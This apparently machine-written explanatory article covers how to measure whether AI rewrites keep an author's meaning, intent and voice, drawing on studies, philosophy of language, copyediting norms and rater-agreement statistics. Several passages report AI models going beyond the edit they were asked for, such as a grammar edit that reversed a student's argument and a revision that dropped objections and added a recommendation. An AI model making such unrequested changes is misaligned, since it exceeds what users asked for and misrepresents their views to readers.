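# Measuring whether an AI rewrite keeps the author's meaning, intent and voice

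## What an AI rewrite is asked to change and to keep

AI rewriting means using a language model to correct, polish or rephrase something a person has written. A language model is a program that has learned to produce text from huge amounts of existing text. The person's text is the source text and the model's version is the rewrite. The two may differ by a comma or by nearly every word. Either way, most people who ask for a rewrite expect a better text that still means what they meant and sounds like them. Measuring whether they get one is hard, partly because people ask for very different things.

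### How common it is

OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than 1 billion people use ChatGPT and lists writing among the leading uses. In the United States, Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,021 adults in March. About half had used an AI service in the past week, and 59% of those users, or roughly 30% of all adults, had at some point used one to write or edit text. According to YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?*, the share of Americans who never use AI to write fell from 60% to 51% in about a year, while the share who do so at least weekly rose from 12% to 17%. But the wording of the question matters a lot. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April poll, only 24% had used AI to draft or proofread written content.

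Most of these surveys combine people who want a new text with people who want their own text changed. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) separates them. Of the 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates it polled in December 2025, 56% had used AI that academic year to generate text and 37% to enhance or edit their writing. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a sample of conversations up to July 2025 and found that writing dominates work-related use. According to a summary from Harvard, about two-thirds of the writing messages at work asked for changes to existing text, though that count includes critiques and summaries. The blog forklightning reports a narrower figure from the study, that 10.6% of all messages asked ChatGPT to edit or critique a text the user supplied. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and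 colleagues, 2026) found 8.07% in 37,845 Australian conversations from 2023 to 2025, collected from people who had agreed to share their chats with researchers in exchange for free access.

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda, 2026) reports that one in ten of 10,000 randomly sampled webpages from July 2026 shows signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing.

### What people ask for

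In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) let 55 people use a language model however they liked while writing a short essay. They used what these people did to define five kinds of revision request: a general revision to improve the whole essay, minimal edits, grammar correction, completion of an unfinished text, and expansion of existing ideas. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) drew up a similar list for scientists who want a sentence polished. Their sample prompts include "Can you fix the grammar of this text?", "Make this paragraph flow more naturally", and requests for a more cautious tone or a version that will convince reviewers.

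Each request gives the model a different amount of freedom. Someone who asks for grammar correction has agreed only to new commas and verb endings. Minimal edits go slightly further, since an unclear word may need replacing. Polishing for fluency also allows changes to word order, sentence breaks and the choice between synonyms, but the author has not asked for stronger claims. A change of tone differs because the author wants the strength or warmth of the text to change, while the facts stay the same. A full rewrite can change any of the wording as long as it keeps the substance. Completion and expansion call for new material, so the model needs to preserve the existing text and the position it argues for.

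A request to "improve" a text is probably the hardest to judge, because the author has not said what would count as better. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, compared it with "rewrite". They had 1,501 UK adults write paragraphs of political opinion, had AI models produce their own versions, and asked readers who did not know which was which to rate both. When a model received the writer's full paragraph, readers' ratings moved by an average of 6.0 points on scales from 0 to 100 if the request was to "improve" it, and by 4.8 if it was to "rewrite" it. The gap is small and only weak evidence, but the milder-sounding word went with the larger change in ratings, which suggests that the name of a request is a poor guide to how much the model will alter.

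The standard for judging a rewrite depends on what the author requested. Content preservation is the degree to which a rewrite keeps the meaning of everything the author did not ask to change. A distortion is a change in meaning, intent or voice that the author did not ask for, so an edit that serves one request well can be a distortion under another.

### The layers of a text

A rewrite can preserve one layer of a sentence and damage another, so it helps to consider five layers separately.

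The facts stated are what the text claims about the world. Commitment is how strongly and how widely the author asserts a claim: "may" against "will", "some" against "all". Stance is the position the author takes on a question, and how extreme it is. Attitude towards the reader covers warmth, deference, reproach and distance. Voice is the wording, rhythm and self-presentation by which people recognise a text as this author's. (Intent, what the author wanted the text to say and do to its readers, can suffer from a change in any of them.)

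In one example that Abdulhai and colleagues print, an AI edit changes several layers at once. A student had argued that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", and had concluded from this that "perhaps America is not ready" for them. The researchers asked Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, for a grammar edit. In its version, the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, so the student's reason now supports the opposite conclusion. The edit drops "perhaps", which makes the claim more committed. It also adds a condition, that America is not ready "until we can implement them efficiently", which turns doubt about the technology into something closer to impatience for it. The chatty "perks" and "cons" become "benefits" and "drawbacks". The model also had an expert's feedback on the essay, which could concern content as well as grammar. That feedback might explain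 the added condition, but it does not explain the reversed comparison.

Even a change the author requested can also alter another layer. Wu and colleagues show a sentence from a health study reporting that 46.6% of participants were primary school graduates and 13% were smokers. In the cautious version, these become "approximately 46.6%" and "roughly 13% identified as smokers". The request covered hedging, but a percentage with a decimal place is not approximate, and "identified as" changes the claim from whether people smoked to how they described themselves. Four researchers judged 282 of the rewritten claims and found 81.8% consistent in meaning with the original, though they often disagreed about which ones had changed the meaning.

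A made-up example is easier to take apart completely. Suppose an employee writes to a manager:

> I think the new rota may leave some of us short, and nobody asked us.

A light edit changes "short" to "short-staffed" and stops there. A heavy edit gives this:

> The new schedule will leave staff short, and employees were not consulted.

The heavy edit reads like competent office prose, and plenty of people would accept it with a glance. It makes the following changes.

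| Layer | Source text | Heavy edit | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | "rota" | "schedule" | A list of who works when becomes a timetable of any kind |
| Facts | nobody asked "us" | "employees" | The author's own group becomes the workforce |
| Facts | "asked" | "consulted" | An ordinary question becomes a formal process |
| Commitment | "I think" | (gone) | An opinion becomes a plain statement |
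| Commitment | "may" | "will" | A possibility becomes a certainty |
| Commitment | "some of us" | "staff" | A part becomes, on the natural reading, everyone |
| Stance | a worry about the rota | a flat objection to it | Same direction, more extreme |
| Attitude towards the reader | a colleague's reproach | a charge of bad procedure | More distance, less warmth |
| Voice | "I", "us", "us" | no first person | The author disappears |
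| Voice | "rota", "nobody asked us" | "schedule", "were not consulted" | British shop-floor speech becomes office English |

Some of these look like synonyms but differ in meaning. Suppose the author works days and the manager discussed the plan only with the night shift. Then "nobody asked us" is true, but "employees were not consulted" is misleading at best. If the manager had instead asked everyone casually in the corridor, the author's sentence would be false, but the heavy edit could still be true, since a chat in a corridor is hardly a consultation.

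The rewrite also keeps a good deal. It still describes a new arrangement, a shortage and a failure to ask, in that order, and the criticism still has the same target. Someone checking only whether the two sentences were "about the same thing" would have to say yes.

Counting changed words is of limited help in judging whether an edit keeps the author's meaning. Editing intensity is the share of the source text's words that do not survive an edit. The heavy edit keeps five of the fifteen words ("the", "new", "leave", "short", "and"), so its editing intensity is two-thirds. The light edit's is one-fifteenth. An edit that changed only "may" to "will" would also score one-fifteenth, but it would commit the author to a prediction the author never made. The light edit may change the meaning too. "Short" could mean short of people, or short of hours and therefore of money. "Short-staffed" allows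 only the first reading, and only the author knows whether that reading is right.

How much of the heavy edit is wrong also depends on the request. If the employee had asked for a formal sentence for a letter to the personnel department, "schedule" would be fine, and dropping "I" arguably would be too. The request for formality still wouldn't justify "will".

### Four statistical terms

Studies of rewriting compare averages over many texts and many readers, and they report the results in a handful of standard terms.

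An effect size describes how big a difference is. The most common one is Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores scatter around their average. Röttger and colleagues found that AI assistance made writers seem 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale. The standard deviation of those ratings was 24.1 for the writers' own paragraphs and 20.5 for the assisted ones, so d is roughly 7.8 divided by 22, or 0.35. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.35 means that a randomly chosen assisted paragraph would seem more confident than a randomly chosen unassisted one about 60% of the time.

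A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were really no difference. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. A significant difference can still be small. Röttger and colleagues found that AI assistance made writers seem less fearful by 0.7 points out of 100, which hardly anyone would notice, but the result was significant because the study had about 2.9 million ratings. A small study can also miss a large difference, so a non-significant result doesn't prove that two texts are equivalent.

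A confidence interval is a range of values around an estimate that shows how precise the estimate is. Ipsos found that 49% of US adults had not used an AI service in the past week, with a margin of error of 2.2 points at the 95% level, so the interval runs from 46.8% to 51.2%. If Ipsos repeated the survey many times and worked out an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true figure.

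Röttger and colleagues asked their writers how acceptable they would find various changes in how they came across, and compared the answers with the size of the changes that AI assistance produced. The changes that writers found more acceptable tended to be larger, with a correlation of 0.68 and a p-value of 0.002. Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relation, from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (both always rise together). It does not show that one thing causes the other.

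### Why preservation alone is the wrong target

The same data show why rewrites are hard to evaluate. AI assistance made writers seem clearer and more informative, which they liked the idea of, but it also made them seem more politically extreme in the same paragraphs, which most did not want.

A test of rewrites has to measure both preservation and quality. If it measured only preservation, no system could score higher than one that returned the source text unchanged, which keeps every fact, every "may" and every trace of the author's voice but improves nothing. A test that measured only quality might well give the top score to the heavy edit of the rota sentence, or to an elegant sentence about something else.

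Averaging the scores for preservation and improvement can hide a loss of meaning. An unchanged copy of the original that scores 100 for preservation and 0 for improvement averages 50, which can tie with a rewrite that is much better written but has lost half of what the author meant. An evaluator has to look at both scores for each rewrite, or set a minimum for preservation and compare quality only among the rewrites that meet it.

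The request also determines what counts as an improvement. The rota sentence has no grammatical mistakes, so if the employee asked only for a grammar check, the unchanged copy is the correct answer. Even the "short-staffed" edit would change more than the employee asked for.

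## What counts as keeping the author's intent

Whether a rewrite keeps what the author meant depends on what "meant" covers. It could be what the words strictly say, what the author was doing by writing them, what the author would agree to, or what readers come away believing. At least six criteria grow out of these answers, and they disagree even about one short sentence. The employee's source text was:

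> I think the new rota may leave some of us short, and nobody asked us.

The heavy edit was:

> The new schedule will leave staff short, and employees were not consulted.

### What the words rule out

The strictest criterion is mutual entailment, under which two texts mean the same if each entails the other. One text entails another if the second is true in every possible situation where the first is true. The heavy edit fails this test because neither text entails the other. In the source, the rota "may" leave people short, so if it didn't, only the edit would be false. A casual chat with everyone in the corridor, on the other hand, would make only the source false.

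Few useful edits would meet this standard. Even dropping "I think" fails it, because a rota could risk causing a shortage without the employee having any opinion about it. But the standard is too loose in one respect, because it would allow a rewrite to replace Pythagoras's theorem with a theorem about prime numbers. Mathematical theorems are true in every possible situation, so each one entails all the others.

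*Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026), an audit of whether AI judges notice small planted changes of meaning, uses a more practical test, which is to look for a situation that the source text permits and the rewrite rules out. The idea rests on the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's 1978 essay "Assertion". Stalnaker holds that people in a conversation share a set of possibilities they treat as still open, given what they take for granted, and that to assert something is to propose ruling some of them out. For example, changing "may persist" to "will persist" rules out the possibility that the effect will disappear, which the source left open.

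The person checking can look for a situation where one version would be true and the other false, without knowing what really happened. In one of Kaliutau's examples, an edit changes a mineral sample's water content from "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent". A true value of 1.49 percent would fit the first version and make the second false. The heavy edit of the rota sentence fails this test in the case where the rota starts and only the day shift ends up short. Even the light edit changes the meaning, since "short-staffed" rules out a shortage of hours alone.

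As it stands, the test catches additions to a claim but not losses. If an edit deletes "and nobody asked us", the rewrite passes because it rules out nothing that the source text allowed, although half the message is gone. To catch losses, the checker also has to look for a situation that the rewrite allows and the source text ruled out, such as one in which the manager asked everybody. Running the test in both directions is equivalent to checking for mutual entailment, but it gives the checker something specific to look for, and a single example is enough to show that the meaning has changed.

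Stalnaker's account also explains why the same edit can matter to one audience and not to another. If the employee and the manager both know that the workplace has only one shift, "us" and "employees" pick out the same people, so swapping the words doesn't change which possibilities the message rules out for them. If the manager forwards the message to a personnel department that doesn't know this, the swap does change what the message rules out for the department.

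### What the author is doing

A claim can be true even when the author doesn't have enough evidence to make it. If the rota does leave everyone short, the heavy edit is right, but it still has the employee making a confident prediction without the evidence for one. Kaliutau takes this point from the philosopher Paul Grice's 1975 essay "Logic and Conversation".

According to Grice, readers assume that a writer is cooperating with them by giving enough information, having evidence for it, staying relevant, and being clear and orderly. They use that assumption to infer what the writer leaves unsaid. "Some of us" does not logically exclude "all of us", but readers infer that not everyone is affected, because a writer who meant everyone would have written that. Readers also take "nobody asked us" as a reproach, although no word in it expresses one, because the remark would be pointless unless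 somebody should have asked.

A rewrite can change such implications without changing the literal content. For example, "Nobody asked us, and I think the new rota may leave some of us short" and the source text entail each other. But the rewrite puts the slight first, and some readers will now think the shortage would result from nobody having asked.

J. L. Austin, in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), separated the words a person utters from the act the person performs in uttering them, such as promising, warning or complaining, and separated both from the effect on the hearer. John Searle later sorted these acts into types and analysed how people perform one by means of another, as when "Can you pass the salt?" serves as a request. On the surface, the employee's sentence reports an opinion and a fact. It is also a complaint, and probably an indirect request to think again. Now take a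 friendlier edit:

> Thanks for the new rota! I think it may leave some of us short, and nobody has asked us yet.

The facts and hedges are still there. Thanks are neither true nor false, so they add no claim that an entailment test could catch. But the thanks and the word "yet" have turned a complaint into something like a reminder. The heavy edit is still a complaint, but it is too strong. "Consulted" has legal significance in British workplaces, where employers must consult staff before certain decisions, such as large-scale redundancies, so the manager might reasonably wonder whether this is the start of a formal grievance.

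A sentence's implications matter a great deal to authors, but it is hard to judge whether a rewrite keeps them. Nobody can list everything a sentence implies, and the implications change with the history between the people involved. Two careful readers could easily disagree about whether "nobody asked us" is a reproach or a weary aside.

### Asking the author

The employee is the obvious authority on what the employee meant. By this criterion, a rewrite keeps the author's intent if the author approves it. Approval can settle questions that the text alone cannot, such as whether "short" referred to people or hours.

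An author's approval usually shows that they are happy to send the rewrite, not that it says what they meant. The employee might approve the heavy edit because it sounds professional, or after only skimming it. Reading it might also persuade the employee that the rota really will leave everyone short. The approval would then be sincere and the text would match the employee's opinion, but only because the rewrite changed that opinion.

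People also submit text that they don't recognise as their own. In the essay-writing experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, participants who relied heavily on the model were significantly more likely to report that the essay they submitted was not in their voice. As study participants, they had little reason to insist on something better. Still, using a text is weak evidence of recognising oneself in it. Approval is stronger evidence when the author has seen each change separately. An author who is asked "You wrote 'may' and the rewrite uses 'will'. Do you want that?" is much less likely to approve without thinking than one who is shown only a clean page of good prose.

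Another way to consult the author is to look at the revision the author would have made without the AI. This has one real attraction: it fixes the standard before the AI's version can influence anybody. Abdulhai and colleagues come close to it with essays that 86 students drafted and revised in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, comparing the students' own revisions with those that three models made of the same drafts. (The students had an expert's feedback, so they were not strictly unaided.)

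Outside such a dataset, nobody can observe how the author would have revised the text. The author's own revision is also a doubtful standard. People often ask for help because their own revision would be worse, and a writer who hasn't noticed that "short" is ambiguous will leave it alone. Authors also change their minds as they revise. If the employee cooled off overnight and deleted "nobody asked us", an AI that had faithfully kept those words would fail the test. And since the same person could write several good revisions on different days, differing from the one they happened to write isn't an error by itself.

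### Asking the readers

The last criterion is whether readers draw the same conclusions from both texts. An evaluator shows the source text to one group and the rewrite to another, then asks both groups how sure the author is, how many people the rota affects, how annoyed the author seems, and what the author wants to happen. If the answers match, the rewrite has kept the intent. This method captures implication and tone without the evaluator having to list them in advance.

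Comparing readers' conclusions about the draft and the rewrite has a weakness, because readers may have misunderstood the draft too. Suppose the employee meant a shortage of people, but half the draft's readers thought of pay. A rewrite that split readers the same way would match the draft while still failing to convey the employee's meaning to half of them. The evaluator could instead compare readers' conclusions with what the employee meant, but someone would have to ask the employee. The choice of readers also matters, since the manager knows the workplace and the personnel department may not.

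Even so, there is a strong reason to care about readers. Most of them never see the source text, so they can't correct for a missing hedge. Kaliutau cites a 2014 study of health news by Petroc Sumner and colleagues, in which 81% of news stories overstated a causal claim when the university press release had overstated it, compared with 18% when the release had not. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration, but the gap is what one would expect if each writer worked from the previous version.

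Authors and readers can disagree sharply about what a rewrite says. Imagine that the employee glances at the heavy edit, likes it and sends it. The manager reads it as an accusation of bad procedure, replies formally and copies in the personnel department. The employee is baffled, having only wanted a quiet word about Thursdays. The rewrite was fine if we judge it by the author's approval, but it distorted the message if we judge it by the reader's conclusions. The reader's conclusions seem to be the better test here, because the employee wrote the message to have an effect on the manager, and it had the wrong one.

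Conversely, the employee might reject "schedule" as a word they would never use, even though the manager would draw the same conclusions from it. That objection is about voice, and showing that readers noticed no difference does not answer it.

No single criterion is enough. For facts and commitment, the best first check is probably whether either version rules out a situation that the other allows, since this requires no guesses about anyone's state of mind. Checking for complaint, warmth and reproach requires readers. Only the author can say which meaning of an ambiguous word was intended or decide that a change is acceptable. But recording an accepted change as "unaltered" loses information that a later reader may need.

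### When a clearer text has to mean something else

A more careful editor could avoid some distortions, but not all. Correcting a misspelling almost never changes the meaning. But when the problem with a sentence is that it leaves something open, an editor can't fix the sentence without settling that point.

Ambiguity is the clearest case. An unambiguous rewrite of "short" has to choose one reading, which rules out situations that the draft allowed. The editor could write "short of people or of hours", but this is clumsier and turns what may have been an oversight into an explicit claim. The vagueness may also have been deliberate. An employee worried about pay might use "short" to raise the matter with a manager without mentioning money, so a clearer sentence would serve them worse.

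Hedges create a similar problem. The employee softens the sentence with "I think", "may" and "some of us". An editor could cut "I think" as redundant because "may" already shows doubt, then cut "may" as too timid for a claim about only "some" people. Each cut seems harmless given what is left, but once "some of us" goes too, the sentence is a flat prediction about everybody.

Following common style advice can add claims the author didn't make, and this happens more often than people realise. Suppose the author wrote "The rota is short and we weren't asked." An editor who wants better flow might join the halves with "because", which turns two facts into a cause and its effect. An editor who dislikes the passive voice might write "management didn't ask us", which accuses someone the author hadn't named. Both additions may be true, but neither follows from what the author wrote, and an author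 who reads quickly will notice only that the sentence reads better.

### The case for the good editor

A serious objection to this is that a draft is only evidence of what the author meant, and often poor evidence. A good editor can work out the intended meaning even when the draft expresses it badly, so a rewrite that departs from the draft may be closer to what the author meant.

Sometimes an editor is plainly right to change what a sentence says to match what its author meant. Suppose a French engineer writes in English, "Our team will deal with eventual problems." French *éventuel* means "possible", so the engineer almost certainly meant problems that might come up, and an editor who knows this will write "any problems that arise". That edit would fail a test against the English words, because the draft suggests that problems will come sooner or later and the edit leaves open that none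 will. But only the edited version matches the engineer's intent, and an editor who merely polished the grammar would have preserved the mistake.

The argument works when something other than the faulty words shows what the author meant, such as the rest of the text, the author's first language, or knowledge of the subject. It is stronger when the editor can ask the author, and when the author will see the correction and can reject it. It fails when the author hadn't finished working out what they meant. If the employee never decided whether the problem was people or hours, there is no intended meaning to recover, and an editor who picks one is making that decision for them.

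One example from Abdulhai and colleagues contains both kinds of change. A student summarised the arguments for and against self-driving cars and finished by saying that the benefits of adopting them "rises to the forefront". When asked for a general revision, gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote that the benefits outweigh the risks. That change is fair, because the student's phrase was awkward but clearly favoured the benefits, and a human editor might have done the same.

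The other changes are harder to defend as recovery. The student attributed the case for self-driving cars to "those for" them, but the rewrite presents most of it as the student's own view. The student also listed four objections, including lost profits in other parts of the economy and situations in which the car is not equipped to decide. The rewrite reduces these to an admission that the technology is imperfect and will need development and regulation. It then ends by recommending continued investment and deployment as "the responsible course", which the student's paragraph never does. The expert's feedback may have called for a firmer thesis, but the rewrite could have made the thesis firmer and kept the objections.

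An AI given one paragraph and the word "improve" often knows less about the author's situation than a good editor would. It may know the subject very well but nothing about the author's workplace, or what the author and the reader discussed last week. Its fluency makes this problem harder to notice, because a wrong guess at the author's meaning reads as smoothly as a correct one.

### What copyeditors and AI developers ask for

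Human copyeditors have long dealt with this problem, largely by agreeing on how much to change and by asking questions. Abdulhai and colleagues cite *The Copyeditor's Handbook* by Amy Einsohn and Marilyn Schwartz (2019) for the norm that copyeditors make small, targeted edits and preserve the author's original voice. The handbook distinguishes light, medium and heavy copyediting. In a light edit, the copyeditor corrects outright errors but only points out passages that seem wordy or convoluted. In a heavy edit, the copyeditor rewrites them. When the meaning is unclear, the copyeditor sends the author a query. For the rota sentence, the copyeditor would write "people or hours?" in the margin.

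The leading AI developers have written down similar norms. Under *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training to describe how its Claude models should think and behave, Claude should read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". In one of the document's examples, a user who asks for better flow in an essay probably doesn't want radical changes, so substantive edits to the content would go too far. Claude should also respect preferences the user never stated, such as a programmer's preference not to have the code switched to another language. The same reasoning would extend to an author who would like to keep "rota". If Claude notices a different problem along the way, it should point it out but need not fix it.

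The closest rule in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's account of how its models should behave, covers requests to "transform" text, for example by translating, annotating or reformatting it. The model should change only what the user asked it to change, though in a chat it may tell the user that other changes are warranted. In OpenAI's example, a user asks only for labels showing what type of data each part of some code handles, and the code contains a likely bug. The right response adds the labels, leaves the bug in place and mentions it. The summaries of the December 2025 and August 2026 revisions in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no change to this rule, though both mention minor edits without itemising them.

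These norms lean towards different criteria. OpenAI's rule protects any aspect of the text that the request leaves out, which is similar to checking for excluded situations. Anthropic's is based on what the person would plausibly want, which is closer to the author's approval. For a grammar check, both should lead to the same edit. For "improve this", OpenAI's rule gives little guidance, because it is unclear which aspects the request leaves out. Anthropic's gives more, but it relies on the model's judgement about what is substantive, and a model can easily mistake replacing "may" with "will" for a change that only affects flow.

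Both documents describe intended behaviour. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as defining how the company wants its models to follow instructions. Claude Haiku's grammar edit, which reversed a student's comparison of benefits and drawbacks, would break both rules.

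When a request is ambiguous, OpenAI wants the model to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. Usually the model should make an attempt and state what it assumed, so that the user can correct it. It should ask first when a mistake would be serious or the request is too unclear to act on. For the rota sentence, the model would return the version with "short-staffed" and add a line saying it took "short" to mean short of people, which would give the employee the same chance to object as the copyeditor's query.

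## How people rate content and style preservation

Researchers usually judge whether a rewrite keeps the author's meaning or voice by asking readers. The result depends on who the readers are, what they can see, how the question is worded, and how the researchers combine the answers. It also depends on whether the readers agree with each other, and they mostly disagree about voice.

### One study from start to finish

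*AuthorMix* (Thillainathan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of the same name that rewrites a sentence in the style of a chosen author. The researchers used human ratings to compare it with four other systems, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

The raters were strangers recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Only first-language English speakers living in Britain or the United States were eligible. Each session covered 18 rewrites and two attention checks, took about 25 minutes and paid £4.79. After exclusions, 55 raters remained.

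The source texts were 50 sentences from old books, mostly novels. Each of the five systems rewrote all 50, which made 250 rewrites. Raters saw the original sentence beside the rewrite and answered three questions:

- **Meaning:** "How well does the rewritten text preserve the meaning of the original?" The options were fully preserved ("same content"), partially preserved ("some content changed, lost, or added") and substantially changed ("meaning is largely different or lost"), scored 2, 1 and 0.
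- **Fluency:** whether the rewrite was fluent and grammatical, yes or no.
- **Style:** which of two authors the rewrite resembled more. Raters saw five sample sentences by the original author and five by the target author, labelled A and B at random. The instructions told them to look at how things were written and ignore what was written.

The descriptions attached to the points on a scale, called anchors, are meant to make one person's 1 mean the same as another's, but they only partly succeed. In one source sentence, a narrator tells some listeners "I want to tell you all". In GPT-5.1's version, the narrator breaks in "at last" and offers to "lay it bare before every one of you". A strict rater would call this partially preserved because the interruption is new, while a relaxed rater would call it fully preserved because the narrator is still announcing the same thing to the same people.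 It is unclear from the anchors whether embellishment counts as added content.

Three people rated each rewrite. The researchers averaged their scores and compared AuthorMix with each of the other systems on the same 50 sentences, so that a hard sentence would lower both systems' scores. AuthorMix averaged 1.61 out of 2 for meaning, not significantly higher than GPT-5.1's 1.51. The weakest system averaged 0.99.

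Very different sets of ratings can produce an average like 1.61. Raters might call 61% of a system's rewrites fully preserved and 39% partially preserved, or they might call about 80% fully preserved and the rest substantially changed. Most authors would much rather use a system that often makes small changes than one that ruins one sentence in five, but they can't tell which they are getting if a study reports only the average.

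### Other ways to ask

AuthorMix tested imitation, so its style question counted a rewrite as a success if raters matched it to the target author. Someone who wants to keep their own voice would want raters to match the rewrite to the original author instead. Raters had to pick one of the two, and they chose the target author for 63% of AuthorMix's rewrites and 40% of GPT-5.1's. They therefore matched the other 60% of GPT-5.1's rewrites to the original author. This is weak evidence that GPT-5.1 kept the original author's voice, because a bland rewrite that resembled neither author would still have been matched to one of them.

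Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting*, asked about voice more directly. Privacy rules often stop universities from sharing students' posts in online course forums, so the researchers built a system that rewrites the posts to make them harder to trace but still read like student writing. Current students saw an original post above two rewrites, one from this system and one from a rival, and chose which "sounds more like it was written by the same person". They could also answer "equally similar". Depending on the rival, 67% to 71% of judgments favoured the new system.

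This kind of question is easy to answer, because people find it simpler to compare two texts than to give one text a number. But the answer only shows which rewrite sounds more like the author, and both may have lost much of what made the author recognisable. For example, the winning rewrites in Li and colleagues' study were designed to obscure who wrote them, and they were harder to trace with authorship identification software than the originals.

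Some of the rivals' rewrites contained unfilled placeholders such as "[Your Name]", which would immediately identify them to raters. When the researchers excluded every pair with such a placeholder, the preference for their system fell slightly, to 62–68%.

Benedict, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *WRAVAL*, a framework from Amazon for testing writing assistants, used a scale of usefulness. Colleagues scored each rewrite from 0 to 3:

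| Score | Anchor |
|---|---|
| 0 | The output isn't a rewrite at all |
| 1 | The rater couldn't use it |
| 2 | The rater would use it after a few small corrections |
| 3 | The rater could use it unchanged |

The zero exists because some models reply to a message when asked to polish it. Such a reply can be fluent and polite but still useless as a rewrite.

The usefulness scale is close to what a user cares about, but it combines quality and preservation in one score. A 1 could mean that the rewrite is clumsy or that it reverses the author's point. The heavy edit of the rota sentence ("The new schedule will leave staff short, and employees were not consulted") might well get a 3 from a colleague who had never met the employee. The raters also had to imagine wanting to use the rewrites, because a language model generated the source texts and no author had a message to send.

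Another approach is to set a minimum requirement that high scores on other qualities can't offset. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2026) did this in *VEILED-SH*, while building a set of test messages for AI systems that may encounter people in distress. They had language models rewrite forum posts as, for example, chat messages or search queries, each in the voice of an invented person. Two of the study's authors reviewed 270 of the rewrites. They rated qualities such as factual fidelity and naturalness from 1 to 5, and separately passed or failed each rewrite on whether it kept the seriousness of the original. About 10% failed, although factual fidelity averaged 4.13. In this setting, a rewrite that makes a crisis sound minor is useless even if it reads naturally, and an average score would have hidden those failures.

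None of these studies asked people to rate rewrites of their own writing. Strangers can judge whether a fact is missing, but they can learn very little about how an author sounds from five sentences or one forum post. Authors know their own voice far better, but may also object to changes that no reader would notice.

All of these raters could also compare a rewrite with an earlier text, usually the source. Showing raters the source is the right design for finding changes, because it makes them more likely to notice a missing "may". But the manager who receives the employee's message has no earlier text to compare it with, so this design is a poor guide to how such readers will respond to a rewrite.

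### How to measure agreement

If two raters choose their answers at random, they will still agree some of the time. Raw agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer, therefore makes raters look more consistent than they are. Chance-corrected statistics try to remove the luck. Most of them have the same form:

(raw agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

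A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as expected by chance, and a negative score means less than expected by chance. The statistics estimate chance agreement differently, which can change the score a lot.

Suppose two raters each judge 100 rewrites as "preserved" or "changed". About half of the rewrites are bad in one batch, and nearly all are good in the other.

| | Mixed batch | Mostly good batch |
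|---|---|---|
| Both answer "preserved" | 45 | 90 |
| Both answer "changed" | 45 | 0 |
| Only rater A answers "changed" | 5 | 5 |
| Only rater B answers "changed" | 5 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement, as Cohen's kappa estimates it | 50% | 90.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Chance agreement, as Gwet's AC1 estimates it | 50% | 9.5% |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each rater gives each answer. In the mostly good batch, both raters answer "preserved" 95% of the time. Two people who did that without looking at the rewrites would both answer "preserved" in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of cases and both answer "changed" in another 0.25%. They would agree 90.5% of the time, slightly more often than the real raters did, so kappa is just below zero.

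Gwet's AC1 is instead based on the assumption that raters guess only when a case is hard. Under this assumption, nearly uniform answers are a sign that few cases were hard. With two possible answers, AC1's formula for chance agreement is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the overall share of one answer. Here that is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%, so nearly all of the agreement counts as real.

Krippendorff's alpha, another common agreement statistic, gives almost the same values as kappa in both batches. Researchers like it because it can handle more than two raters and missing answers, and on an ordered scale it can treat ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5. Krippendorff recommended an alpha of at least 0.8 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones.

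The table may cast doubt on the common view that the low kappa in the mostly good batch is a paradox or a fault in the statistic.

The raters each flagged five rewrites, with no overlap. AC1 is the fairer summary for estimating how many rewrites are fine, because the raters agree well on that. But they don't agree on which rewrites are distorted, so a kappa near zero is appropriate when the purpose is to find those.

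Tan and colleagues' reviewers checked whether each rewrite still contained traces of the forum it came from. Only 1.2% did, and the kappa was 0.000. Kappa is exactly zero when one reviewer flags some rewrites and the other flags none, which is probably what happened here, since failures were so rare.

### Where raters agree and where they don't

The highest agreement comes from a study that planted errors. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, built 500 rewrites to test which automatic scores detect a change of content. For each source sentence, they made one rewrite that changed the style a lot but kept the content, and another that changed the style less but swapped, dropped or invented information. In one example, a headline about the president of China having lunch with the Brazilian president became one in which he "enjoys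 lunches with the Brazilian first lady".

Three people rated each rewrite from "very poor" to "very good" on how well it preserved content that was unrelated to the requested change. Alpha was 0.768 overall and ranged from 0.645 for requests to be more polite to 0.817 for requests to be more formal.

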